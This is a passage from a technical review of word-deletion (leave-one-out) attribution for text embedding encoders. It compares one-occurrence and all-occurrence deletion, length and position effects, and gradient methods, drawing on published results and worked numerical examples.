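| Delete one word | 75.9 |
| Delete 10% of words | 75.9 |
| Delete 20% of words | 72.2 |
| Delete 30% of words | 68.2 |
| Replace 15% of words with BERT's guesses | 62.2 |

These results fit the idea that a single word often matters to a sentence's meaning. An encoder that learns to treat "The film is not good" and "The film is good" as equivalent should do worse at judging similarity. Replacing words with BERT's guesses did more harm than deleting 30% of the words, which suggests that plausible substitutes can change a sentence's meaning more than deletions do.

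*ConSERT* (2021) reports better results for a related technique called token cutoff, which erases the vectors of 15% of the tokens before they enter the network. It was one of the two most effective of the four alterations compared, and did much better than dropout. But token cutoff keeps the erased tokens' positions in the sentence, so it is closer to the zero vector in the experiment by Hase and colleagues than to deletion. Text with words removed and no blanks left in their place may still be foreign to an encoder trained on blanked tokens.

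*ConSERT* also shows that contrastive training can change the role of common words. Leaving the 34 most frequent tokens out of the average that forms BERT's embeddings raised their agreement with human ratings from 53.86 to 61.66. After contrastive training, leaving out frequent tokens improved the score by less than 0.3. Words such as "the" and "of" apparently distort BERT's embeddings much more than those of a contrastively trained encoder, so results from plain BERT may exaggerate how much deleting a common word matters in a modern encoder.

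More recent work favours cropping, which keeps only part of a text. In *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025) trained the language model MPNet on 24,347 abstracts of machine-learning papers. Across 19 tests, cropping averaged 51.8% and dropout 46.9%. But each crop consisted of two complete sentences, so this training exposes the model to shorter texts but not to broken grammar.

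They also note that the best current encoders mostly learn from collected pairs, such as questions with answers or titles with articles, rather than from altered texts. Titles often leave out verbs and words like "the", so these encoders were probably trained on plenty of text that isn't in full sentences. It is unclear whether this makes "She sat on the of the river" any less foreign to them.

Training an encoder to match a text with a copy that is missing some words directly reduces the embedding shift that leave-one-out measures. Deleting a word might barely move a Contriever embedding because Contriever has learned to ignore missing words. That small shift would correctly describe Contriever, which does depend less on individual words, but it would be a poor guide to how much the word matters in another encoder.

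Training can't make an encoder ignore every word, because the loss also rises when a text's embedding is close to those of other texts' partners. If "flooded" is the main word that distinguishes one report about a river from the others in the batch, ignoring it would raise the loss. Deleting words that set a text apart from others in the training data should therefore tend to shift its embedding the most. Neither Izacard and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested this.

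### Length and position

Deleting a word makes a text shorter and moves the later words forward. Either change could affect the embedding whatever the word means.

*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) warns that encoders trained with dropout can learn to compare lengths instead of meanings. The two copies of a sentence always have the same length, and the other sentences in the batch usually have different lengths, so the encoder can match the copies by length alone. Deleting a word could therefore shift such an encoder's embedding partly because the text is shorter. This matters little when ranking one-token words within a text, because each deletion shortens the text equally. But a rare word that the encoder splits into four tokens might get a higher score just because deleting it removes more tokens.

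Comparing shifts across different texts is riskier. Earlier research found that longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, which could make every shift in a long text look small. Gao and colleagues argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that length is not the main cause. They found that embeddings are most alike when the texts move between different subjects. A shift of a given size might therefore mean something different in an article about one topic than in an equally long article about several.

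In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) tested the effect of position on embedding models, including BGE-m3, E5-large-v2 and an online service from Cohere. They removed up to half of the sentences from the beginning, middle or end of each text. Removing half from the beginning left the median similarity to the original 10.6% lower than removing half from the end.

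Writers often put their main point first, which could explain why opening sentences tend to get more weight in an embedding. Lee and colleagues therefore estimated how much each sentence contributed to the embedding of the whole text, then repeated the analysis with the sentences in random order. Whichever sentence came first still tended to get more weight. They suspect this is because developers cut off the ends of long training texts, so encoders are trained on more beginnings than endings. A word may therefore score higher near the start of a document than near the end. The deletion score would correctly reflect the word's effect on the embedding, but readers who take it as a measure of the word's meaning would misinterpret it.

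Removing half of the sentences from the middle left a median similarity of 95% with the original. Some encoders give even unrelated texts a high similarity, which weakens this result, but it still shows that these encoders can tolerate large cuts if the remaining sentences are complete. Inserting meaningless filler text disturbed the embeddings more than removing sentences did. Neither edit left a gap inside a sentence, so the results don't show how the encoders would respond to broken grammar.

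### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies separates strangeness from lost information when a single word disappears from a text that a modern encoder embeds. One way to do so would be to compare each broken text with a fluent text that lacks the same information. Deleting "bridge" from "The old bridge collapsed" leaves "The old collapsed". "The old thing collapsed" is fluent and says almost as little about what fell down. The shift then splits into two parts:

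E(d) − E(broken) = [E(d) − E(fluent)] + [E(fluent) − E(broken)]

The first part mostly reflects the lost information, and the second mostly the strangeness. "Thing" has some meaning too, so the experiment would need several fluent versions of each sentence, for example with "structure" or "object" instead. The differences between their embeddings would show how much of the second part comes from the choice of filler.

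The sentences should include both grammatically required words and optional ones, and the encoders should include Contriever, one encoder trained without deletions, and one built from a large language model. If the broken and fluent versions rank the words in nearly the same order, strangeness does little harm to leave-one-out, even if it makes every shift somewhat larger. If grammatically required words rank much higher with the broken versions, the critics are right. The MaSF test could provide a further check by comparing broken texts with intact ones, because it examines the numbers inside a network and doesn't need a classifier's labels.

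Testing the claim about chance would require training the same encoder several times from different random starting points. Embeddings from different runs can't be compared directly, since each run may arrange them differently, but the rankings of the words can. If Hase and colleagues are right, the rankings should vary more between runs for texts with missing words than for fluent ones. González-Márquez and colleagues found that training on as few as 10,000 short texts can greatly improve a language model's embeddings, so a research group could feasibly train ten small encoders.

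## Whether to remove one occurrence of a word or all of them

A report about a flood might use the word "river" a dozen times. Someone who wants to know how much "river" affects the report's embedding can delete one occurrence or all twelve, and the two edits can give very different scores.

DeepSE and LIME remove every occurrence of a word. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) explains that if a text contains "good" ten times and LIME selects the word for removal, all ten disappear. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a method for detecting texts that an attacker has altered to fool a model, instead masks one position at a time. It does this for the 20 most important words and measures the cosine distance between the embeddings before and after each masking.

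Liu, North and Faust did not test their objection that removing every instance of a word could change what the document means.

### Two kinds of change in meaning

Deleting every mention of the river changes the report's meaning by removing its information about the river. Leave-one-out is supposed to measure the effect of that loss.

The objection is stronger when the edit also changes what the remaining words mean. Suppose the report says that "the bank collapsed". The many mentions of "river" make it clear that this was a riverbank. If they were all deleted, the sentence could be about a financial crisis. The embedding would then shift both because "river" is gone and because "bank" is read differently. Deleting one mention out of twelve would probably leave enough context to prevent the new reading.

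Whether this matters depends on the purpose. If a search company wants to know what embedding it would have stored had the author never written "river", both effects belong in the answer. If it wants the word's own contribution, it needs to separate them. With mean pooling and access to the token vectors, a rough separation is possible. Let R be the average of the other words' final vectors in the original text. Then

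E(d) − E(d without w) = [E(d) − R] + [R − E(d without w)]

The first bracket is the effect of leaving the word's own vectors out of the average. The second is the effect of how all the other vectors change when the encoder processes the text without the word. If the second bracket is small, the objection hardly matters for that word. If it is large, it is harder to interpret, because it would include any information about the river lost from the vectors for "flooded" and "bridge", as well as any change in the sense of "bank".

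### Words with two senses, negations and synonyms

A word with two senses can cause the opposite problem, a score that is too low. Suppose "bank" appears once for the river's edge and once for a lender, with final vectors x₁ and x₂. If the other vectors stay the same, deleting both occurrences from a text of n tokens gives a shift of

(x₁ + x₂ − 2E(d)) / (n − 2)

If x₁ differs from the average by (0.5, −0.5) and x₂ by (−0.5, 0.5), deleting both occurrences leaves the embedding unchanged. This makes the word look irrelevant, even though deleting either occurrence alone would move the embedding.

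Such cases are probably rare. *One Sense Per Discourse* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992) found that when an ambiguous word such as "sentence" appears at least twice in a well-written text, all its occurrences are extremely likely to have the same sense. For example, an article that uses "sentence" to mean a criminal's punishment seldom also uses it in the grammatical sense. Web pages that combine unrelated news items might break this pattern more often.

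Deleting one occurrence of a negation can change the meaning more than deleting all of them. "It is not true that the drug is not safe" means that the drug is safe. Deleting both occurrences of "not" keeps that meaning ("It is true that the drug is safe"), but deleting only the first reverses it ("It is true that the drug is not safe"). The objection to removing every occurrence therefore doesn't always support removing just one.

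Synonyms can preserve a document's meaning even when every occurrence of a word is deleted. If the flood report also uses "stream" and "waterway", a reader may lose little without "river", but the encoder may respond more strongly. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that search encoders such as Contriever strongly favour exact matches between names. A query containing a short name like "US" matched a document better when the document also used the short name than when it used "United States". Deleting every "river" could therefore lower a report's similarity to a query about rivers even though the report is still clearly about one. The drop would correctly reflect the effect of the word, but measuring how much the embedding depends on the subject would require deleting the synonyms too.

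### How much a change in meaning moves an embedding

As the earlier examples of negation showed, an edit can reverse a text's meaning and hardly move its embedding. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* examines a program that compares embeddings to check whether an edited instruction still means the same thing. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Similarities ranged from 0.83 to almost 1 across 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, and from 0.87 to 0.99 across 15 faithful rewrites. The ranges overlap so much that the size of a shift is a poor indicator of whether the meaning survived.

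That program used a weak encoder configuration. In the same audit, better encoders usually distinguished reversals from paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words. With the two strongest encoders, the paraphrase was closer to the original than the reversal was in 79 to 90% of comparisons, although the test used only ten pairs of each kind per task.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, which is also the source of the headline about polar bears, provides a larger test. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, used a tool to negate one sentence in each pair, and embedded everything with current general-purpose encoders. On average, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to

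- a sentence that people had rated as very different in 99% of cases,
- a sentence rated as roughly equivalent, with some important detail changed, in 52% of cases, and
- a sentence rated as almost fully equivalent in 23% of cases.

Negating a sentence thus moves its embedding about as far as changing an important detail does, which is much less than a reader would expect from a complete reversal of meaning.

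Cao then gave more weight to the entries of the embedding that best distinguish negations from paraphrases. This made the encoders noticeably better at recognising negation without further training. The embeddings therefore contain information about negation, but it has little influence on ordinary cosine similarity. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead trains encoders further on examples of negation and hedging from a large language model. Deleting "not" should shift the embedding more in an encoder trained this way.

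For most encoders, then, deleting every "not" in a document could reverse many of its claims but shift the embedding only slightly. Contrary to the objection, the change in meaning would not inflate the score.

### Averaging rewards frequent words

A different problem with removing every occurrence is that common words get higher scores. The simplest case is an encoder that averages fixed word vectors, so that a word has the same vector v wherever it appears and deleting it leaves the other vectors alone. If k of the n tokens are the word in question, deleting them all removes kv from the sum and leaves n − k tokens:

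E(d without w) = (n × E(d) − kv) / (n − k)

Subtracting E(d) from both sides gives the movement of the average:

E(d without w) − E(d) = k / (n − k) × (E(d) − v)

The average moves directly away from v. In a text of 100 tokens, deleting one occurrence of a word gives a factor of 1/99, or 0.010. Deleting all five occurrences gives 5/95, or 0.053.

This can reverse a ranking. In the following invented example, "flooded" is much more distinctive than "river" but appears only once.

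| Invented numbers, text of 100 tokens | "river" (5 times) | "flooded" (once) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the word's vector to the average | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Movement after deleting one occurrence | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Movement after deleting all occurrences | 0.021 | 0.010 |

"Flooded" ranks first when we delete one occurrence at a time, and "river" ranks first when we delete every occurrence of a word. Both rankings are accurate. Five copies of a vector shift an average about five times as much as one copy, so this kind of encoder depends more on "river" overall, even though a single occurrence of "river" contributes less than the single occurrence of "flooded".

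In this simple case, the choice hardly matters, because either score can be worked out from the other. Dividing 0.021 by five gives 0.0042, almost the same as the score for one occurrence. Masking doesn't avoid the effect of frequency either. If a mask has the vector m, replacing all k occurrences moves the average by k/n × (m − v), which also grows with k.

### Max pooling can hide repeated words

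With max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each position, the score for deleting one occurrence of a word may not indicate the score for deleting all of them. Suppose two occurrences of "river" both have the value 0.9 in some position, and the next highest value in the text is 0.2. Deleting either one leaves the maximum at 0.9, so each scores zero alone and the two scores add up to zero. Deleting both lowers the maximum to 0.2, a change of 0.7.

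In a real encoder, two occurrences have slightly different vectors because their contexts differ. If the values were 0.90 and 0.88, deleting the first would lower the maximum by 0.02. The score would no longer be zero, but it would still greatly understate the word's effect on the embedding.

Few current text embedding models use max pooling, but similar redundancy can arise earlier in the network. If the vector for "bridge" can include the same information from any of several mentions of the river, deleting one mention may barely change that vector.

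### MDERank's comparison of four masking methods

*MDERank*, a keyphrase method, masks a phrase and measures how much the document's embedding changes. It normally masks every occurrence of the phrase. The paper also tests three alternatives, including masking only the first occurrence, and masking each occurrence separately and using whichever changes the embedding most.

The last alternative deals with phrases inside other phrases. "Support vector machine" contains "support vector", "vector machine" and "machine", which could all end up in the list of keyphrases. This method starts with the longest phrases, and a shorter phrase can mask only words that a longer one hasn't already masked. The score for "machine" then excludes its appearances in "support vector machine".

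The table gives F1@5, the score out of 100 for how well a method's top five phrases match the ones people chose.

| Collection | All occurrences | First only | Most influential only | No overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspec | 26.17 | 27.93 | 27.93 | 29.25 |
| SemEval2017 | 22.81 | 20.56 | 20.56 | 21.50 |
| SemEval2010 | 12.95 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.26 |
| DUC2001 | 13.05 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 12.05 |
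| NUS | 15.24 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 9.61 |
| Krapivin | 11.78 | 4.61 | 4.65 | 8.50 |
| Average | 17.00 | 12.72 | 12.72 | 15.20 |

Masking one occurrence worked slightly better than masking all of them on the short Inspec abstracts, but far worse on the long NUS papers, even though BERT received only the first 512 words of each paper. Masking one occurrence can therefore be too little even in a text of about a page.

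Zhang and colleagues explain that masking a single occurrence doesn't change the meaning of a long document much. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method only ranks phrases, and the ranking wouldn't change if every shift shrank by the same proportion. More likely, a phrase's importance affects these small shifts so little that other factors determine the ranking. One is the phrase's length, since masking three tokens disturbs a text more than masking one. Zhang and colleagues expected masking the first occurrence to favour long phrases, and to do well on collections where people had also chosen long ones, such as Inspec. Max pooling may also have contributed by hiding the loss of words that appear elsewhere in the text, but the comparison doesn't include average pooling, so we can't tell how much.

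Masking the first occurrence and masking the most influential one gave identical scores on five of the six collections. The first occurrence may usually have been the most influential, or the choice may not have affected which phrases ranked highest.

These results support removing every occurrence to find out what a document is about, but they don't show that doing so describes the encoder more accurately. People tend to choose keyphrases that a paper repeats, so any method that favors frequent phrases has an advantage. YAKE, which uses word statistics such as frequency and position but no embeddings, scored 7.85 on NUS, twice the score for masking one occurrence. Masking all occurrences scored almost twice as high as YAKE, so the embedding shifts probably reflect more than how often each phrase appears.

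### Repetition in search encoders

MDERank used plain BERT. For encoders trained to produce text embeddings, most of the evidence comes from adding words instead of removing them. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, studied TAS-B, a search encoder from 2021. They repeatedly added a word from a query to the end of a document, and compared each resulting document with a version of the same length in which the filler word "a" replaced the last copy. They measured how well each version matched the query.

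An extra copy usually improved the match, but by less and less. Beyond ten copies, the improvement was below 0.5%. Adding a second copy made the match worse in about 8% of cases, and adding an eleventh made it worse in about 39%.

If deletion works the same way in reverse, scores for single occurrences will make repeated words look unimportant. Suppose "river" raises a document's similarity to a query by 0.10 if it appears once, 0.15 if it appears twice and 0.17 if it appears three times. Deleting one of three occurrences lowers the similarity by only 0.02. Three such scores add up to 0.06, but deleting all three lowers the similarity by 0.17. A single occurrence could even get a negative score although deleting every occurrence would make the document match much worse.

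TAS-B's attention may be part of the reason. Van Marken and Petcu found two places in the early layers where an added word drew mainly on other occurrences of the same word. The encoder therefore doesn't process the occurrences independently, contrary to the averaging formula's assumption. The results also suggested that the first occurrence counts more than later ones, so a word's score may depend on which occurrence we delete.

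The experiment used only the 100 queries for which adding a word made the most difference, and van Marken and Petcu warn that a document ending in the same word ten times is probably unlike anything in the training data. They had also planned to replace every occurrence of a query word with a filler, which would have been closer to deletion, but they dropped this test because only about 10% of the documents contained the word. Those documents contained it 1.8 times on average, so for short passages like these, the choice between removing one occurrence and removing all of them will often make little or no difference.

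Fayyaz and colleagues tested repetition with more natural text. They took a sentence that answered a question about a person or thing, then added two sentences from the same article. The search encoders scored the text higher when the added sentences repeated the name from the question. The sentences with the name were probably also more relevant in other ways, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

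A harsher test combined repetition with other weaknesses. One document repeated the name at the beginning but didn't answer the question, while the other contained the answer among unrelated sentences. Eight search models, including the recent ReasonIR-8B, scored the document with the answer higher in at most 8% of 250 cases. If a search engine returned the document without the answer, deleting one mention of the name might not reveal the cause, because the others would remain. Deleting every mention would be more likely to show how much of the score came from the name.

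### Choosing what to delete

The right edit depends on what someone wants to find out.

| Question | What to delete |
|---|---|
| How much does the embedding depend on this word? | Every occurrence |
| Which mention of the word has the most effect? | One occurrence at a time |
| Has someone tampered with a particular word in the text? | That occurrence |
| How much does one sense of an ambiguous word matter? | Every occurrence with that sense |
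| How much does the embedding depend on a subject? | The word and its synonyms |

Removing every occurrence is the better default for a document map or a search result, where the question is usually about the word as a whole. The choice will matter most for nouns, because a document's main nouns tend to recur and strongly influence similarity. Opitz and colleagues describe a study in which the similarity between two sentences depended more on shared nouns than on shared verbs or long descriptions.

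Measuring both kinds of deletion shows whether the occurrences affect the embedding independently. In the averaging example, deleting all five mentions of "river" moved the embedding by 0.021, and the five separate movements add up to 0.020, so the mentions contribute almost independently. If deleting them all has a much larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, the remaining mentions were probably making up for the loss of any one. If it has a much smaller effect, the mentions may be moving the embedding in different directions, and it is worth checking whether the word has two senses.

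Removing every occurrence also makes the out-of-distribution problem worse. Deleting "river" twelve times can break twelve sentences, and deleting every "the" could break most sentences in a document. A frequent word might then score highly partly because removing it damages the grammar of so many sentences. One way to check is to delete the same number of other words of the same kind, chosen at random, and see how far the embedding moves. If deleting twelve random nouns moves it as far as deleting "river" twelve times, the score reflects the number of deletions more than the word.

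## Whether deletion and gradients name the same words

A gradient estimates how much the model's output would change if a word were deleted. When the estimate is accurate, both methods rank the words of a text in the same order, and people can use whichever is more convenient. The estimate is very good for a simple average of word vectors, but it can be poor for a real encoder. Almost all the published comparisons use classifiers or language models, not text embedding models.

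### Gradients as estimates of deletion

If an edit is small, the output changes by roughly the gradient multiplied by the size of the edit. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?*, use this to estimate the effect of erasing a word from a classifier's input. Erasing replaces the word's vector x with zeros, so the edit is −x and

f(text) − f(text with x erased) ≈ ∇f · x

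where f is the output and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the word's vector. The right-hand side is the gradient times the word vector.

Deletion also closes the gap. To imitate it in an encoder that averages fixed word vectors, we can give each token a presence weight s, which is 1 if the token is in the text and 0 if it isn't:

E = (s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ)

Suppose a word with vector v occurs k times. If the weights of all its occurrences drop from 1 to 0, the gradient gives an estimated movement of

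k / n × (E(d) − v)

Under the averaging formula, the true movement from deletion is in exactly the same direction, but its factor is k / (n − k) instead of k / n.

| Text of 100 tokens | 1 occurrence | 5 occurrences | 30 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor from the gradient | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.30 |
| Factor from deleting all occurrences | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.43 |
| Sum of the factors from separate deletions | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.30 |

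The gradient almost exactly matches the sum of the separate deletions. Neither accounts for each deletion shortening the text, which increases the effect of the next deletion.

The error can change a ranking only if a word makes up a large share of the text. Suppose that in a 100-word text, "the" occurs 30 times and its vector is 0.10 from the average, while "river" occurs 5 times and its vector is 0.70 from the average. Then "river" ranks first by gradient, with 0.035 against 0.030, but "the" ranks first by deletion, with 0.043 against 0.037. Few nouns are that frequent, so in this simple encoder the two methods would nearly always agree about the words readers care about.

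### An output whose gradient is always zero

The cosine between a text's original embedding and its embedding after an edit measures how far the edit moved the text, but its gradient at the unedited text can't show which words matter. The cosine there is 1, its maximum, so the gradient is zero. The gradient times the word vector is therefore zero for every word, however much the embedding depends on that word. The dot product that Crabbé and van der Schaar use to explain representations has the same problem if every embedding has length 1.

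Deletion avoids this because it changes the text itself and doesn't rely on the slope. Measuring the whole embedding shift with derivatives requires the Jacobian, the table of derivatives for every entry of the embedding. A fair comparison between deletion and ordinary gradients therefore needs a different output, such as the similarity to a second text or a coordinate on a map.

### Redundancy, saturation and curvature

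Real encoders do more than average fixed vectors, and the gap between the two methods can be much wider. Repeated information is one cause. Suppose a text mentions a river twice, the mentions have strengths a and b, and the encoder registers the river with a strength of

f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the two mentions have strengths a and b of 0.8 each, f is 0.96. Multiplying the gradient by the strength gives each mention a score of 0.16. Deleting either mention lowers f to 0.80, a fall of 0.16, so the two methods agree. But deleting both mentions lowers f by 0.96, while the two gradient scores add up to only 0.32. Gradients and single deletions can therefore agree while both understate how much the encoder depends on a word.

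Deletion and gradients can give different results for a single occurrence of a word when the output saturates. In the earlier example, the output stops rising once the word is strong enough, so the gradient is zero even though deleting the word has a large effect.

In general, the error depends on how much the output curves between the full text and the edited one. For a single input number x,

f(x) − f(0) = x f′(x) − ½ x² f″(z)

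where f′ is the slope, f″ is the rate at which the slope changes, and z is some point between 0 and x. If f is x² and x is 3, the gradient gives an estimate of 18, but the true fall is 9.

Liu, Meng and colleagues found signs that curvature matters more in newer networks. When they used more points on the path for integrated gradients, the method got better at finding words whose erasure changed the output. It improved more for BERT than for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence. They concluded that BERT's output is less smooth. Most current text encoders are transformers, like BERT, so deletion and gradients may agree more on an LSTM than on a modern encoder.

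### How well the two methods agree in practice

Liu, North and Faust called DeepSE's explanations similar to their own but gave no figure for the similarity. Both methods picked out "smoking" in COVID-19 articles, but each group tuned its own copy of BERT, so the match doesn't show that the methods would agree on the same encoder.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*. To test whether attention weights show which words matter to a network, they compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out. They used LSTMs with attention, trained for tasks such as judging film reviews, spotting diabetes in medical records and answering questions about news articles. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

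Leave-one-out correlated with gradients more strongly than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, and gradients correlated with leave-one-out more strongly than with attention, by about 0.25. The sentence pairs in SNLI were the only exception. Jain and Wallace published the direct correlations between leave-one-out and gradients on a separate website, but the paper's other results give a rough estimate. Attention's correlations with the other two methods averaged about 0.3 across the tasks, which would put the correlation between leave-one-out and gradients at roughly 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.5, the two rankings put three out of four pairs of words in the same order.

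*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to the study, describes leave-one-out and gradients as correlating well. They correlate better with each other than with attention, but two methods with an agreement of 0.5 could still often name different words.

Two features of the design could have lowered the figure. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, but the network recomputed them after each deletion. Kendall's tau also gives the order of two unimportant words as much weight as the order of two important ones. Jain and Wallace's gradient score does suit the comparison, however. They took the derivative with respect to the number that marks a word as present, which is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the word vector, and then ignored the sign.

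Their results also suggest that mixing information between words makes attention and gradient scores agree less. On short film reviews, the two had a correlation of 0.69 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before combining them, but about 0.39 in the LSTM, which mixes information between words. This comparison involves attention instead of deletion, but text encoders mix words at every layer, so deletion and gradients might also agree less in them.

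Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the quality of deletion and gradients, not how often they agree. They scored explanations of classifiers on five properties, including faithfulness, agreement with words people had highlighted, and consistency between similar models. The deletion method replaced one token at a time with zeros. The table gives the average over the five properties for BERT, on a scale from 0 to 1.

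| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times word vector, length | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient times word vector, average | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Both gradient methods multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the word vector. One then takes the length of the resulting vector, and the other takes the average of its entries. The average ranks words exactly as the first-order estimate of erasure does, since it is the same dot product divided by a constant. The average did worse than real erasure on two of the three tasks. The length did best, although it doesn't estimate the effect of erasing a word.

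Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the best of those they tested. That may be true for their purposes, but it doesn't mean gradients are a good substitute for deletion. On film reviews, random scores also beat erasure, so the average over the five properties may not be reliable there.

Measuring agreement on a text encoder would be fairly simple. A researcher could take the similarity to a second text as the output and score each occurrence of a word by multiplying the gradient by the word vector, by setting the vector to zero, and by deleting the word. Differences between the first two scores would come from curvature, while differences between the last two would arise because deletion closes the position that zeroing leaves empty. It would also make sense to compare the top five or ten words separately, since those are the ones a reader would see.

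### Circular tests of faithfulness

The usual way to test an attribution method is to remove the words it ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. If the test removes only one word, no method can beat leave-one-out, because leave-one-out tries every single-word deletion and ranks the one with the largest effect first. A gradient can at best tie with it by ranking the same word first.

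Leave-one-out has no such guarantee when a test removes several words. In the example with two mentions of a river, each mention scores 0.16 alone, so a word that scores 0.20 would rank above both, even though removing both mentions together changes the output by 0.96. This may be why gradients scored higher than erasure on faithfulness in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, who masked the words in steps of 10% until none were left.

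Liu, Meng and colleagues studied the circularity directly. They built one test for each of three definitions of importance and tried all the methods on all the tests, using 300 texts from each of three collections. Plain gradients and their refinements did best on the test that made small changes to the word vectors. The gradient times the word vector and integrated gradients usually did best on the test that erased whole word vectors, and a ranking by attention weights did best on the test that blocked attention. The pattern was similar for film reviews, business reviews and news.

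They argue that a method can be faithful only to a definition that someone has chosen in advance. Some definitions are still more useful than others. If a search company asks whether a document would have matched a query without a certain word, it is asking about deletion, and a gradient can only estimate the answer. A gradient directly measures how stable the match is under tiny changes to the word's vector, but few users of a search engine would ask about that, because nobody can make such tiny changes when editing a text.

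### A test with fluent edits

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, designed a test that doesn't leave gaps in the text. It uses two language models, a predictor that classifies texts and an editor that rewrites them:

1. The predictor, Gemma-2b, labels a text, for example as a positive review.
2. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured that label over the runner-up.
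3. The test masks the top 10% of tokens, and the editor fills the gaps with words meant to change the label.
4. If the label stays the same, the test masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

A method does well if the editor needs to change few words. The researchers trained the editors to restore randomly masked words in labelled texts.

The researchers checked whether the edited texts were natural by measuring how probable they were under the predictor. A text failed if it was less probable than 99% of the original texts. With an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, deleting the highest-ranked tokens made between 20% and 81% of the short film reviews fail, depending on which attribution method ranked the tokens. When the editors changed the reviews instead, 1% to 11% failed. With a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, hardly any texts failed with either kind of edit. The out-of-distribution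 problem may therefore depend heavily on how a model was trained.

The next table shows the average percentage of tokens masked (lower is better), using the smallest of the three editors and 200 texts per collection.

| Method | Short reviews, fine-tuned | Long reviews, fine-tuned | News, fine-tuned | Short reviews, instruction | Long reviews, instruction | News, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
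| Length of the gradient | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 46.6 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient times word vector | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

Erasure and gradient length did about equally well. With the fine-tuned model, gradient length was slightly better on both kinds of review, and erasure was slightly better on news. This test, which doesn't delete anything, therefore gives no strong reason to prefer either method.

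The gradient times the word vector is supposed to estimate the effect of erasing a word, but it did worse than erasure in five of the six columns. On the short reviews with the fine-tuned model, it needed an extra 5% of the tokens, so the two methods must have ranked many words differently. Integrated gradients should have been a better estimate, but did about as badly as random choice with the fine-tuned model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five points on the path, which may have been too few.

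The test is biased toward methods that find words whose replacement can change a label, which need not be the words that produced the label. The limit of 50% also narrows the range of scores, because a text whose label never changes counts as 50. On news with the instruction-following model, no method consistently beat random choice. Using the test on an encoder would require a goal other than changing a label, as with minimal sets of words.

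### Keeping the same number of words

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different flaw in two popular tests for language models. The sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, which is between 0 and 1, and checks how well the model's next-word probabilities are preserved. The comprehensiveness test instead removes each word with that probability and checks how much the next-word probabilities change.

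A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more words in the sufficiency test. On a collection of film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and common gradient methods kept about 20. Value Zeroing, a close relative of deletion that sets a token's representation to zero inside the network, kept 8. Random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, higher than the 0.089 of the best common gradient method, only because they left more of the text.

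Huang and Chan address this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.04 average 0.34, while their square roots, 0.8 and 0.2, average 0.5. The ranking stays the same. They repeated the tests for shares from 5% to 95% and combined the results into one score, where higher is better. The models were versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion.

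| Average over five collections | Value Zeroing | Gradient times word vector | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, Llama | 0.495 | 0.504 | 0.427 |
| Sufficiency, Mistral | 0.463 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| Comprehensiveness, Mistral | 0.516 | 0.493 | 0.499 |

For sufficiency, the two methods are practically tied, and Huang and Chan report that no method dominates. For comprehensiveness, the gradient's apparent lead with Llama comes entirely from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions with unusually high scores. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing averages 0.57 and the gradient 0.55. Random scores are also close behind in some of these comparisons, so the tests may not distinguish good rankings from bad ones very well.

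Keeping the same number of words makes the comparison fairer, but the tests still set word vectors to zero, so they measure how well each method predicts the effects of erasure. As with the fluent edits, the results are about the words a language model predicts next, and don't show which words affect an embedding.

### Correcting for curvature

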